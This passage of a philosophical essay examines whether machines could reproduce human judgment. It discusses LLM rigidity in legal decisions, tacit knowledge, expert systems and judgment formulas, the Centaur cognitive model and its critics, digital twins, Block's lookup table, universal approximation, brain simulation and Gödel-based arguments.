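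The second study makes the judges harder to defend. If they departed from the law out of a sense of justice, one would expect their departures to depend on something relevant to justice, but the experiment found no effect of sympathy. Posner himself said that some of the judges made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's description of his lecture. An apparent mistake under South Dakota's flexible standard may be a considered choice, but Wyoming's rule leaves very little room for discretion.

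Some human tendencies are clearly worth losing. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) gave five models legal stories that were identical except for details such as the prestige of someone's occupation, and found that these details swayed the models less than they sway people. Few people would call it a loss of judgment if a model ignored whether a witness was a surgeon or a cleaner. So we cannot tell whether a machine judges better just from how rarely it departs from the rules; we also need to know which departures it avoids.

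Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a system can apply rules without further rules for applying them. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People weighed the legal rule against the justice of the particular case, while the models mostly ignored justice when instructed to follow the law and disregarded the law when instructed to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, which is more success than Posner and Saran had with GPT-4o, but they remained far more rigid than people.

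This is consistent with the restaurant experiments, in which models took account of a rule's purpose as well as its text. The models were asked whether Derek broke the rule, and a rule's purpose helps determine what the rule means. A judge also has to decide what to do about Derek. She may think that he broke the rule but that the owner should let him stay anyway, and to reach that conclusion she has to weigh the rule against something outside it.

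No rule sets how much weight law and justice should each get, so Kant would expect a system that has only rules to fail here. The models Katz and Zamir tested had not learned to weigh them either, but that doesn't show that a network couldn't. If experienced judges balance law and justice in ways that other judges recognise as reasonable, then by the argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith their decisions have a pattern. Posner attributes the models' rigidity to learning from the "official story" of the law. Judicial opinions and textbooks present decisions as following from the rules, even when other considerations moved the judge, so a model trained on them learns much more about how judges justify their decisions than about how they reach them. He and Saran also suspect that developers have trained the models to respect the rule of law. In either case, the rigidity would come from the models'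 training, which developers could change. Nobody has yet tested whether a model trained on the decisions themselves, with the facts that the opinions leave out, would balance law and justice as judges do.

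## Can a model reproduce judgments that people cannot explain?

If judges decide partly on grounds that their opinions leave out, a model has to learn those grounds from the decisions. Asking the judges might not help, because skilled people often cannot say what they base their judgments on. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face among thousands, but most cannot say which features they use.

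### The argument from tacit knowledge

Critics of AI built an argument on Polanyi's observation:

1. People make many judgments by using knowledge that they cannot state.
2. To get a computer to do something, someone has to state how to do it.
3. So nobody can get a computer to make those judgments.

The philosopher of science Ragnar Fjelland revived this argument, which he took from Dreyfus, in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020).

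The first premise could mean that the person who has the knowledge cannot state it, or that nobody can. Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle shows the difference. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and memorising it would not keep a beginner upright. But Polanyi could write it down, so an observer can sometimes state what the skilled person cannot.

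The second premise was true of the "expert systems" that many AI researchers built in the 1970s and 1980s. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist about how she reached her conclusions and turned her answers into if-then rules. This sometimes worked well. MYCIN, a Stanford program, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists who did not know which recommendations came from the program accepted 65% of MYCIN's and at most 62.5% of any doctor's in the comparison. Evidently doctors could state enough of what they knew about a few kinds of infection for the rules to work. But the interviews were slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called getting knowledge out of experts the field's bottleneck.

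In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They based one set on a plant pathologist's account of the diseases. A learning program produced the other from a few hundred descriptions of diseased plants, each with its diagnosis. On new plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the correct diagnosis first about 72% of the time, and the learned rules about 98%. The pathologist presumably did better than the rules he had stated, as Polanyi would have expected. People could also read the learned rules, which expressed something the expert had not put into words.

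A system that learns from decisions makes the second premise false, because an expert's past decisions supply the correct answers for its training even if she can't explain them. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that language models, image generators and game-playing programs all rely on this kind of learning, because engineers found ways to produce correct answers, often from the data itself. He adds that almost any problem can be recast, in some trivial sense, as learning from correct answers. The achievement was to find versions with corrections precise enough for a system to learn from.

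Fjelland recognised that deep learning might seem to make the argument obsolete. He based his conclusion on another of Dreyfus's claims, that computers do not grow up in a culture or act in the world. That claim may be right, but it concerns a machine's experience and would matter just as much if people could explain everything they know.

### Mistaken reasons

People's explanations can also be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers cited things like the knit, and none mentioned position. Nearly all said no when asked directly whether position could have influenced them.

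Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible reason for what they did instead of observing the real one. In another of their studies, people read about a job applicant, rated her, and said which details had affected their ratings. Their answers closely matched those of outsiders who were only asked to guess which details would affect such a rating. For most of the ratings, neither group's answers matched the effects the researchers measured.

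Critics replied that a cause of a choice need not be a reason for it. A shopper who works along the row from left to right may slightly favour the pair she touched last. If so, she is telling the truth when she says the last pair felt softer, even though its position made it feel that way.

When a system is built from interviews, a false reason can do more damage than a missing one, because the builder has no sign that the resulting rule is wrong. A system that learns from choices avoids this problem. But a person's explanation is also part of the role her judgment plays, so on the input-output reading, a complete implementation would have to reproduce it too. If she prefers the stockings on the right and mistakenly credits the knit, the system would have to make the same choice and give the same reason.

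### A formula in place of the expert

Psychologists built models of experts' decisions long before neural networks became practical. The method, called "bootstrapping", fits a weighted sum to an expert's past judgments and then uses the sum in the expert's place.

Suppose an admissions tutor rates applicants from 0 to 10 by their grades and an essay. She has rated eight applicants, two of each kind.

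| Grades | Essay | Her two ratings | Her average | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor | Good | 3 and 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Good | Poor | 5 and 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Good | Good | 7 and 9 | 8 | 8 |

If good counts as 1 and poor as 0, the weighted sum that fits her ratings best is

rating = 2 + 4 × grades + 2 × essay

The tutor may never have noticed that she gives grades twice the weight of the essay. She also does so inconsistently. She gave a 5 to an applicant with good grades and a poor essay, and a 5 to another with poor grades and a good essay. The formula always gives the first applicant a 6 and the second a 4.

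The correlation between her ratings and the formula's is 0.91, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. Suppose the formula's ratings have a correlation of 0.50 with how well students later do, and her departures from the formula are unrelated to how well they do. Then her own ratings have a correlation of 0.50 × 0.91, or about 0.46, with how well students do. In that case, the formula predicts better than she does because it applies her policy consistently.

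Lewis Goldberg found this effect in 1970. Twenty-nine clinicians had judged whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic from the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's judgments. The clinicians' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, while the formulas averaged 0.31. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Esther Kaufmann and Werner Wittmann confirmed that such formulas generally outperform the judges they come from, and found no clear sign that this depends on the field or the judge's expertise.

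Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that weights chosen at random, as long as each had the correct sign, did about as well as the formula on Goldberg's data, with an average correlation of 0.30. Most of the formula's benefit therefore came from its consistency, and very little from anything that distinguished one clinician's weights from another's, so its success does not show that it captured the expert's tacit knowledge.

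Comparing the formula with the expert is more relevant to the question of implementation. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth (2008) analysed 249 judgment tasks from five decades of research and found an average correlation of about 0.8 between people's judgments and the weighted sums fitted to them. That is high for such a simple model, but it leaves about a third of the variation in people's judgments unexplained.

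Some of that remainder is inconsistency, and some is judgment that a weighted sum cannot express. A second tutor, for example, might want both good grades and a good essay, and always give an 8 to applicants who have both, a 3 to those who have only one and a 2 to those who have neither. The best weighted sum would give them 7, 4 and 1, and its correlation with her ratings would be 0.90, almost the same as for the first tutor. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether a tutor adds up the merits inconsistently or consistently does something else. Paul Hoffman had already warned in 1960 that such a formula can predict a clinician's judgments without describing how the clinician reaches them.

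A weighted sum also uses only the facts it receives. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts with high confidence whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg will ignore the prediction. Like Dreyfus's goldenrod, the broken leg is relevant only once, and the formula has no variable for it.

### Centaur

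A language model doesn't need a variable for each fact, since it can take in anything that someone can describe in words. Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, is the most ambitious attempt so far to learn human decisions this way. They built it by training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on records of 160 psychological experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices.

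The researchers first rewrote each experiment as text. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow well in which of two gardens. The text for one participant gives the instructions and then reports, round by round, which tree he saw, whether he planted it and how many points he got. Participants did not have to explain their choices. Training penalized only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict what people did next rather than how instructions usually continue. Training left Llama's weights fixed and changed only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

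Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average penalty on their responses was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the response the participant actually gave. The penalty was 0.58 (about 56%) for Llama and 0.56 (about 57%) for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur did better than the specialised model in every experiment that had such a model, except one.

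The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Psychologists usually adjust the other models to each individual, but here each used the same settings for everyone. Centaur could still adapt to each participant by using their earlier choices.

The model also made good predictions for some experiments outside its training data. That data included a task in which people choose spaceships to look for treasure on distant planets, and the model predicted choices better than either alternative when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. It also did better than both when a task with two options was given a third. Training lowered the penalty from 1.92 to 1.65 on logic questions from a law school admission test, a kind of problem that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

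In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on a more distant kind of task, using nine studies in which programmers read code and answered questions about it, such as what a confusing fragment would print. Centaur predicted the programmers' responses more accurately than Llama did. Its predictions also improved more than Llama's with information about the task and relied less on the programmers' earlier answers.

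These results are hard to reconcile with the view that knowledge must be stated before a machine can use it. They are also far from input-output equivalence. Given how inconsistent people are, a penalty of 0.44 might be close to the best possible or far from it. Almost all of the choices come from short, artificial tasks, and the participants are mostly from rich Western countries.

### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

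A model can predict a person's choices well and still behave differently from him when it plays by itself. Suppose a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The left one pays out more often at first, but halfway through the right one becomes better. He notices after a few rounds, so he chooses left 55 times and then right 45 times. A model that predicts "the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If it plays by itself, starting with left, it chooses left every time.

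Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used this distinction to test Centaur in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. When Centaur played the slot machines using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted less accurately but adapted in a more human way. This part of the test compared the models with a simple learning formula rather than real participants, though people usually switch within several rounds.

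They found a similar problem in the horizon task, which is part of Centaur's training data. People explore an uncertain option more if they have six choices left than if they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur's simulated choices did not show this effect. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning, Centaur persisted with old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do.

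Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite about the horizon task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points per choice and people 52.8, and the two explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how choices changed over the rounds, which can differ even when average rewards match. On the spaceship task, Centaur's simulated participants did vary as people do. Some repeated whatever had just earned a reward, some planned by working out which ship usually reaches which planet, and some did both.

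Even imperfect simulations may be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents used fifty experiments on participants simulated by Centaur to propose theories of how people choose. Researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with people. Some of the theories also held for people, so Centaur's choices contain information about human choices, although the two aren't interchangeable.

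Centaur also departs from human behaviour in more obvious ways. Science (2025) reported that, in tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, it recalled far more digits than a person can and gave superhuman reaction times. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of the human mind, so simple changes to an experiment produce wildly implausible behaviour. These are failures on the input-output reading too, because forgetting affects how a person responds, and a model that never forgets will respond differently whenever memory matters.

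### Did Centaur learn the tasks or a shortcut?

People often repeat their last choice or alternate between options, whatever the task. A model could predict many of their choices by learning these habits and ignoring what the task is about. Xie and Zhu reported in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they gave it little more than the sequence of past choices.

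In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to output the letter J whenever the marker that introduces a choice appears. A model that understood and followed the order would always answer J. Centaur continued to predict the participants' real choices, and did so better than the specialised models in all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of keys pressed, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models in two tasks. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

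The result with the false order has another possible explanation. The text still contained the participant's record, which showed him pressing both J and other keys. Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict people, and a human observer who read that record would also expect the participant to keep ignoring the order. Centaur's success with bare sequences of keys is better evidence of a shortcut. Even so, it did worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using some of what the researchers removed.

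Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do "shift the burden of proof" (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). Centaur's makers did not answer Live Science's questions.

Oh and Gobet (2026) took up that burden in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the text step by step in 27 experiments. For each step, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

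R = (ln k − penalty after removal) / (ln k − original penalty)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the penalty for guessing among them. With two options, that penalty is 0.69. If a model's penalty rises from 0.44 to 0.48, then R is 0.21/0.25, or about 0.84.

When Oh and Gobet removed the instructions, the average R was also 0.84. When they also replaced the content of each round with vague phrases, so that a participant saw "a shape" and won "some points", R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the sequence of choices, it was −0.26. R would have fallen very little for a model that had learned only habits of repetition. These averages come from models with at most 14 billion weights, and two tasks that Xie and Zhu had studied are predictable from past choices, so both teams may be right about the experiments they examined.

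Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier rounds. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order carries no information, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In a task about taking money now or later, each offer depends on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. The models therefore seem to use the information relevant to each task, but this doesn't show whether they use it as people do.

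The smaller models also show that a good fit reveals little about how a model works inside. A model with 0.6 billion weights, given enough added weights to train, predicted new participants as well as a 70-billion-weight reconstruction of Centaur. Size did matter on unfamiliar experiments. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on experiments like those in the training data, but only three did so on eighteen new experiments. Training on human choices apparently teaches a small model a lot about the kinds of experiments it was trained on and less about people in general.

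### Behaviour without cognition

Centaur's name recalls psychologists' old hope that a single theory of the mind would replace hundreds of separate theories of memory, choice and learning. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur leads away from that goal, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of cognition proposes mechanisms, which rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. But a network could learn that pattern as easily as the true one if it were in the training data.

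Binz and colleagues had a partial answer to this in their paper. In one experiment, people try to predict a partner's moves in simple economic games, and the partner is either a person or a program with matching statistics. Centaur predicted the human partners correctly 64% of the time and the program 35%, so the trained model does not predict all behavior equally well. Orr and colleagues could reply that they object to the method, which would have modeled the program equally well if trained on the program's choices. That seems right, and it means that the model's likeness to people comes from the data and not from any idea about how people think.

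Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has about 7,000 weights for every human choice in its data. This exaggerates the problem, since training changed only about 100 million weights, but that is still roughly ten for every choice. Their more serious complaint is that people in the original experiments saw pictures and responded under time pressure, while Centaur read a description. Nobody has given the written versions to people. Strictly speaking, Centaur and the participants were never in the same situation, so their responses cannot establish input-output equivalence.

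Centaur's makers make modest claims about process. They say the next step is to turn the model into a unified theory, and Orr and colleagues acknowledge that the published paper is more cautious than the first draft. The makers' strongest evidence about process comes from brain scans. People in the scanner did a version of the spaceship task with a different story, either the magic carpets or an abstract one, and a statistical model could predict their brain activity better from Centaur's internal states than from Llama's. For people reading ordinary sentences, the advantage was only 0.007 in correlation.

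*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* weakens this evidence. Its researchers gave other language models a description of how this kind of task works, without training them on anybody's choices, and some showed no statistically significant difference in fit from Centaur. Models without such training also matched the brain scans well. The paper calls it an "ascription fallacy" to infer from human-level performance that a system works in a human way. This inference is especially tempting with Centaur because its makers trained it to agree with people, but that training makes its agreement unsurprising.

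Binz and colleagues also showed how a model that explains nothing can help people find an explanation. Participants in one experiment chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts of differing reliability. Psychologists had proposed three strategies, which give the experts these weights:

| Strategy | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
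| Weigh experts by reliability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Count the positive ratings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the best expert | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, used the data to generate the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. This strategy fitted the data better than any of the three, but not as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues found that whenever Centaur predicted a choice correctly and the new strategy did not, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A blend of counting and following the best expert fitted as well as Centaur, and a person can understand it. The researchers concluded that people combine two simple strategies rather than weighing the experts by reliability.

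This is a good example of making tacit knowledge explicit, but the last step claims too much about how people decide. If the blend gives equal weight to the two strategies' scores for each product, the experts' weights come to 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. The result is still a weighted sum, with weights that fall slightly more steeply than in the strategy it was supposed to replace. Someone who blends the two strategies would therefore make the same choices as someone who weighs the four experts this way. To tell which a participant is doing, researchers would need other evidence, such as how long she takes or which ratings she looks at first.

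### Models of one person

Goldberg made a separate formula for each clinician. Centaur adapts to a participant within one session, but its data do not link a person's responses across experiments, so it cannot show whether a model has captured how one person judges many different things. Several teams have tried to test this with "digital twins", language models that are given a long record of a person's answers and asked to respond as that person would.

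People do not always give the same answer twice, so researchers compare the accuracy of a "twin", a model that imitates a particular person, with that person's own consistency. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model's answers to a standard social survey matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the twins were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Olivier Toubia, George Gui and colleagues built twins from the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. These twins matched people's answers about 72% of the time, and the people matched their own about 82% of the time, a ratio of 88%.

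Much of the accuracy behind these impressive ratios may have nothing to do with the individual being modeled. Suppose that on a typical question 65% of people give the most common answer. A twin that always gives that answer, using no information about the individual, is right 65% of the time. If people agree with themselves 81% of the time, its ratio is 65/81, or 80%.

A harder test is whether the twins differ from one another as the people do. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Gui, Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies with people and their twins and compared the two on 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and her twin's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, as GPT-4o's did about the guide dog in the restaurant. A detailed record of someone's past answers helped a twin capture how she differed from others, but did not make it much better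 at predicting her exact answers.

Digital twins do not yet achieve input-output equivalence with particular people, even on surveys, where every question and answer is already in words. Tacit knowledge may be part of the reason. An interview records only what a person can say about herself, and that can be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have told an interviewer that they chose by the knit, which was not the real reason. Goldberg's formulas and Centaur learned from what people did instead. Nobody has yet recorded the same people making many kinds of decisions, often enough to measure their consistency, and trained a model of each person on those decisions.

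## Does mathematics show that a suitable machine exists?

Centaur and the digital twins are attempts to build a machine that judges as people do. Their failures don't show that such a machine is impossible. Several writers have tried to settle whether it is possible with mathematics and physics alone. Some argue that a machine with the right responses must exist, and others that it cannot.

### A table of every conversation

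Suppose a questioner has two turns and can choose from three remarks each time. A machine needs a reply to each of the three opening remarks and to each of the 3 × 3 = 9 sequences of two remarks, so a table of 12 replies covers every possible conversation. More turns and more remarks require a bigger table, but it stays finite as long as the conversation has a maximum length.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described such a table for typed conversations of up to an hour. Programmers record every possible conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine finds a recorded conversation that starts the same way as the current one and types the next line. It works like Anna's memorised multiplication table, but covers everything anyone could say.

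The table would be enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, strings of 1,000 words. Most are gibberish, but Block considers a rough estimate of 10^1,500 sensible conversations (100 sentences, with 10^15 possibilities for each), which is still more than the number of particles in the universe. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) calculates that a questioner limited to 85 words per turn, mostly common ones, could type about 3 × 10^367 different things each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atom. The table would also have to include pauses, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

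Block replies that he only needs the table to be logically possible. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, and he thought his machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". McDermott objects that someone could fill the table automatically, by running a computer model of a mind on every possible conversation and storing the results. It isn't obvious that storing a mind's answers in advance would remove the intelligence behind them. This dispute doesn't matter on the input-output reading of completeness, because the table gives the right responses either way.

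Block extends the idea from typing to all the senses. He argues that rounding off the signals from a person's sense organs finely enough would not affect her behaviour, so she can receive only finitely many different sequences of signals in a given time. He also points out that people die, so nobody can keep up a conversation forever. If he is right, some finite table matches everything a person would do in any life she could lead. If her responses vary from day to day, the table can list several with a probability for each.

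A computer can look up an entry in any finite table, given enough memory. This holds even if the person's brain does something no computer can do, because the table only has to match the person's replies. The argument assumes there is a fact about what Aunt Bertha would say in each conversation, or at least definite odds for each possible reply.

A complete implementation therefore exists in the mathematical sense, but this is a very weak sense, since the table could not fit in the universe. It is more useful to ask whether a machine of reasonable size could give the same responses. A few lines of code can replace some huge tables, such as a table of the products of all pairs of 20-digit numbers. Aunt Bertha's brain is small and produces all her replies, so a compact system with the right responses is possible, but this does not show that a computer could be such a system.

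### What a neural network can represent

Some defenders of AI appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which Seo also cited in earlier versions of his paper. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any margin of error ε greater than 0. Then there is a neural network g with a single layer of units between its input and output such that

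|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

The units can use almost any continuous function, as long as it isn't a polynomial. A common choice is r(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Five such units are enough to imitate f(x) = x² between 0 and 1:

g(x) = 0.2 r(x) + 0.4 r(x − 0.2) + 0.4 r(x − 0.4) + 0.4 r(x − 0.6) + 0.4 r(x − 0.8)

The graph of g consists of five straight pieces that follow the curve. It meets the curve at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and is never off by more than 0.01 in between. Ten pieces would reduce the largest error to 0.0025. Outside the region, the network's error has no limit. At x = 10, for example, g gives 17.2 when the right answer is 100.

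Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that no machine will ever have human general intelligence. They accept the theorem but raise three objections to using it against their view. First, it shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on finite data would find it. Second, it applies only within a bounded region, while living things face an open and changing range of situations. Third, it assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that there is one for intelligence.

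The first objection is correct, but it concerns whether a suitable machine can be obtained, not whether one exists. The second is weaker than it seems because new things do not require new kinds of input. When people first saw a smartphone, their eyes received a pattern of light within the range that eyes can register. The signals that a person can receive in a lifetime are bounded, even if the world is open-ended.

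The third objection raises a real difficulty, because a woman may judge the same case differently at 60 than she did at 20, while a function must always give the same output for the same input. One can get around this by counting her whole history as part of the input and making the output a probability for each response. Using probabilities also helps with the requirement of continuity, since her probability of saying "guilty" can rise smoothly with the evidence even though the verdict is all or nothing. But no theorem about networks can show that these probabilities exist. Like the table, the theorem assumes that people's responses follow some definite pattern.

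The theorem also doesn't guarantee a network of manageable size. The simplest construction divides each input's range into steps, and with ten steps per input, a 1,000-pixel picture would need roughly 10^1,000 units. Practical networks are much smaller, which suggests that the functions people care about are far simpler than the worst case, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the theorem shows that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck".

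### Simulating a brain

Physics might supply a machine that is smaller than the table. The argument has three steps:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes.
3. So a computer can simulate a human brain, and with the same inputs the simulation would respond as the person would.

People sometimes defend the second step by citing the Church-Turing thesis. In a common formulation, the thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out any computation that a person could do by following a step-by-step procedure with pencil and paper. The thesis does not cover brains or weather, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that philosophers of mind often misunderstand it.

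The argument needs a stronger principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised by finite means. Ordinary Turing machines cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in Deutsch's sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. An ordinary computer can still approximate a quantum one, though it may need far more time.

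Quantum mechanics describes how an isolated system changes over a time t by the formula

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system and how its parts interact, i is the square root of −1, and ħ is a constant of nature. Applying U(t) to the system's starting state gives its state at time t. Simulating a brain this way therefore requires knowing H and the brain's starting state. The simulation also needs to include whatever the brain exchanges with its surroundings, because no living brain is isolated.

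Landgrebe and Smith object first that Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture about physics, and that physics has good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations. They are right that the principle is unproved, and those who use it often treat it as an assumption. For example, Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, assumes a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis so that he can apply computer science to the question of whether the universe could be a simulation. But the argument about brains does not need the whole principle. It would still hold if physicists discovered an exotic particle that no computer can simulate, as long as brains did not depend on it.

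Their second objection is that nobody could ever get the information the simulation needs. A brain contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and no one can measure all their states or write down the equations for all their interactions. This is surely true of particles, but a simulation might not need that much detail. Block mentions a machine that would instead use a neurological theory from the distant future to compute how the states of a person's neurons change. Landgrebe and Smith think that intelligence requires the whole system to function, and they point to how intoxication impairs intelligence. But intoxication shows that the brain's chemistry matters, not that each particle does. The atoms in a brain constantly jostle at random, yet people keep making much the same judgments.

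The third objection is that even an exact simulation of a brain would not predict an open environment. It would reproduce only one of the many courses of events that could have happened. This would be a problem for forecasting a person's life, but an implementation of her judgment only has to respond to whatever happens next as she would. Landgrebe and Smith themselves hold that the human brain can respond suitably to situations it has not been prepared for. If so, an exact simulation of the brain, connected to the same inputs, could too. Small errors would presumably make the simulation drift from what the person does, but it could still stay within the range of what she might have done.

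Their concession about simulation matters more than any of these objections. They are materialists, and they do not claim that the workings of a complex system are uncomputable once somebody knows them. They write that such systems could be simulated in principle without contradicting their thesis, which is that we cannot obtain the necessary models in practice. So although they call general machine intelligence "mathematically impossible", their argument is about whether we can attain it. The argument depends on whether learning from data fails for non-ergodic processes, roughly those whose past is not a fair sample of their future.

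The argument from physics is therefore fairly strong. Someone who accepts that judgment depends on the brain and its surroundings, and that the relevant physics is computable, should also accept that a suitable machine could exist. Both premises are plausible, but neither has been proved mathematically.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The best-known mathematical argument against such a machine starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system does not prove G".

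If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false. That would make the system inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas applied this theorem to minds in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed a version of the argument in 1989. Lucas reasoned that any computer that does arithmetic embodies a formal system. If that system is consistent, the computer cannot prove its own G, but a human can see that G is true. He concluded that no computer can be a complete model of the mind.

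Hilary Putnam had already published the usual reply in 1960. A person can see only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system can prove this conditional statement too. The system cannot prove its own consistency, according to a second theorem of Gödel's. People may have good reasons to think that a few simple axioms are consistent, but a program that reproduced a mathematician's whole mind would be so complicated that nobody could just see that it never contradicts itself.

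Rapaport adds that a different computer could prove that the first one's G is unprovable and recognise that G is true, so doing this does not require a human. People also have blind spots of the same general kind. C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Anyone else can see that it is true, but that does not make their minds superior to his.

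Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent systems, and mathematicians make mistakes. Turing thought they could not find entirely new methods without making them. A machine that reproduced a mathematician's judgment would have to make mistakes too, so its assertions would not form a consistent system, and the theorem would not limit which truths it could assert.

Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would not rule out Block's table. A mathematician writes a finite number of pages in her life, and some finite table contains everything she would write in response to anything she might read. At most, the argument could show that no computer matches an idealised mathematician who never errs or dies.

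Rapaport sees a general obstacle to proofs of this kind. To prove that no program can solve a problem, mathematicians usually assume that some program does and derive a contradiction. This requires an exact definition of the problem, and "cognition" is an informal notion. "Judgment" is informal too, so a proof would have to replace it with something exact, and would apply only to that replacement. For the same reason, Rapaport doesn't expect anyone to prove that cognition *is* computable.

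In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collect dozens of theorems about the limits of AI, and warn that some are too specific to be of much use or depend on hidden assumptions. They classify Gödel's and Turing's results as limits on deduction, that is, on reaching complete certainty. They assume from the start that intelligent behaviour is computable, so they do not take these results to show that intelligence is beyond computers.

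### A fixed system of judgment

Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, claims to prove that no fixed algorithm can handle every act of giving symbols their meaning. In Liu's framework, some of a language's symbols are "grounded", meaning they connect directly to experience, and the rest are defined using other symbols. A symbol is "groundable" if tracing its definitions back eventually leads to at least one grounded symbol.

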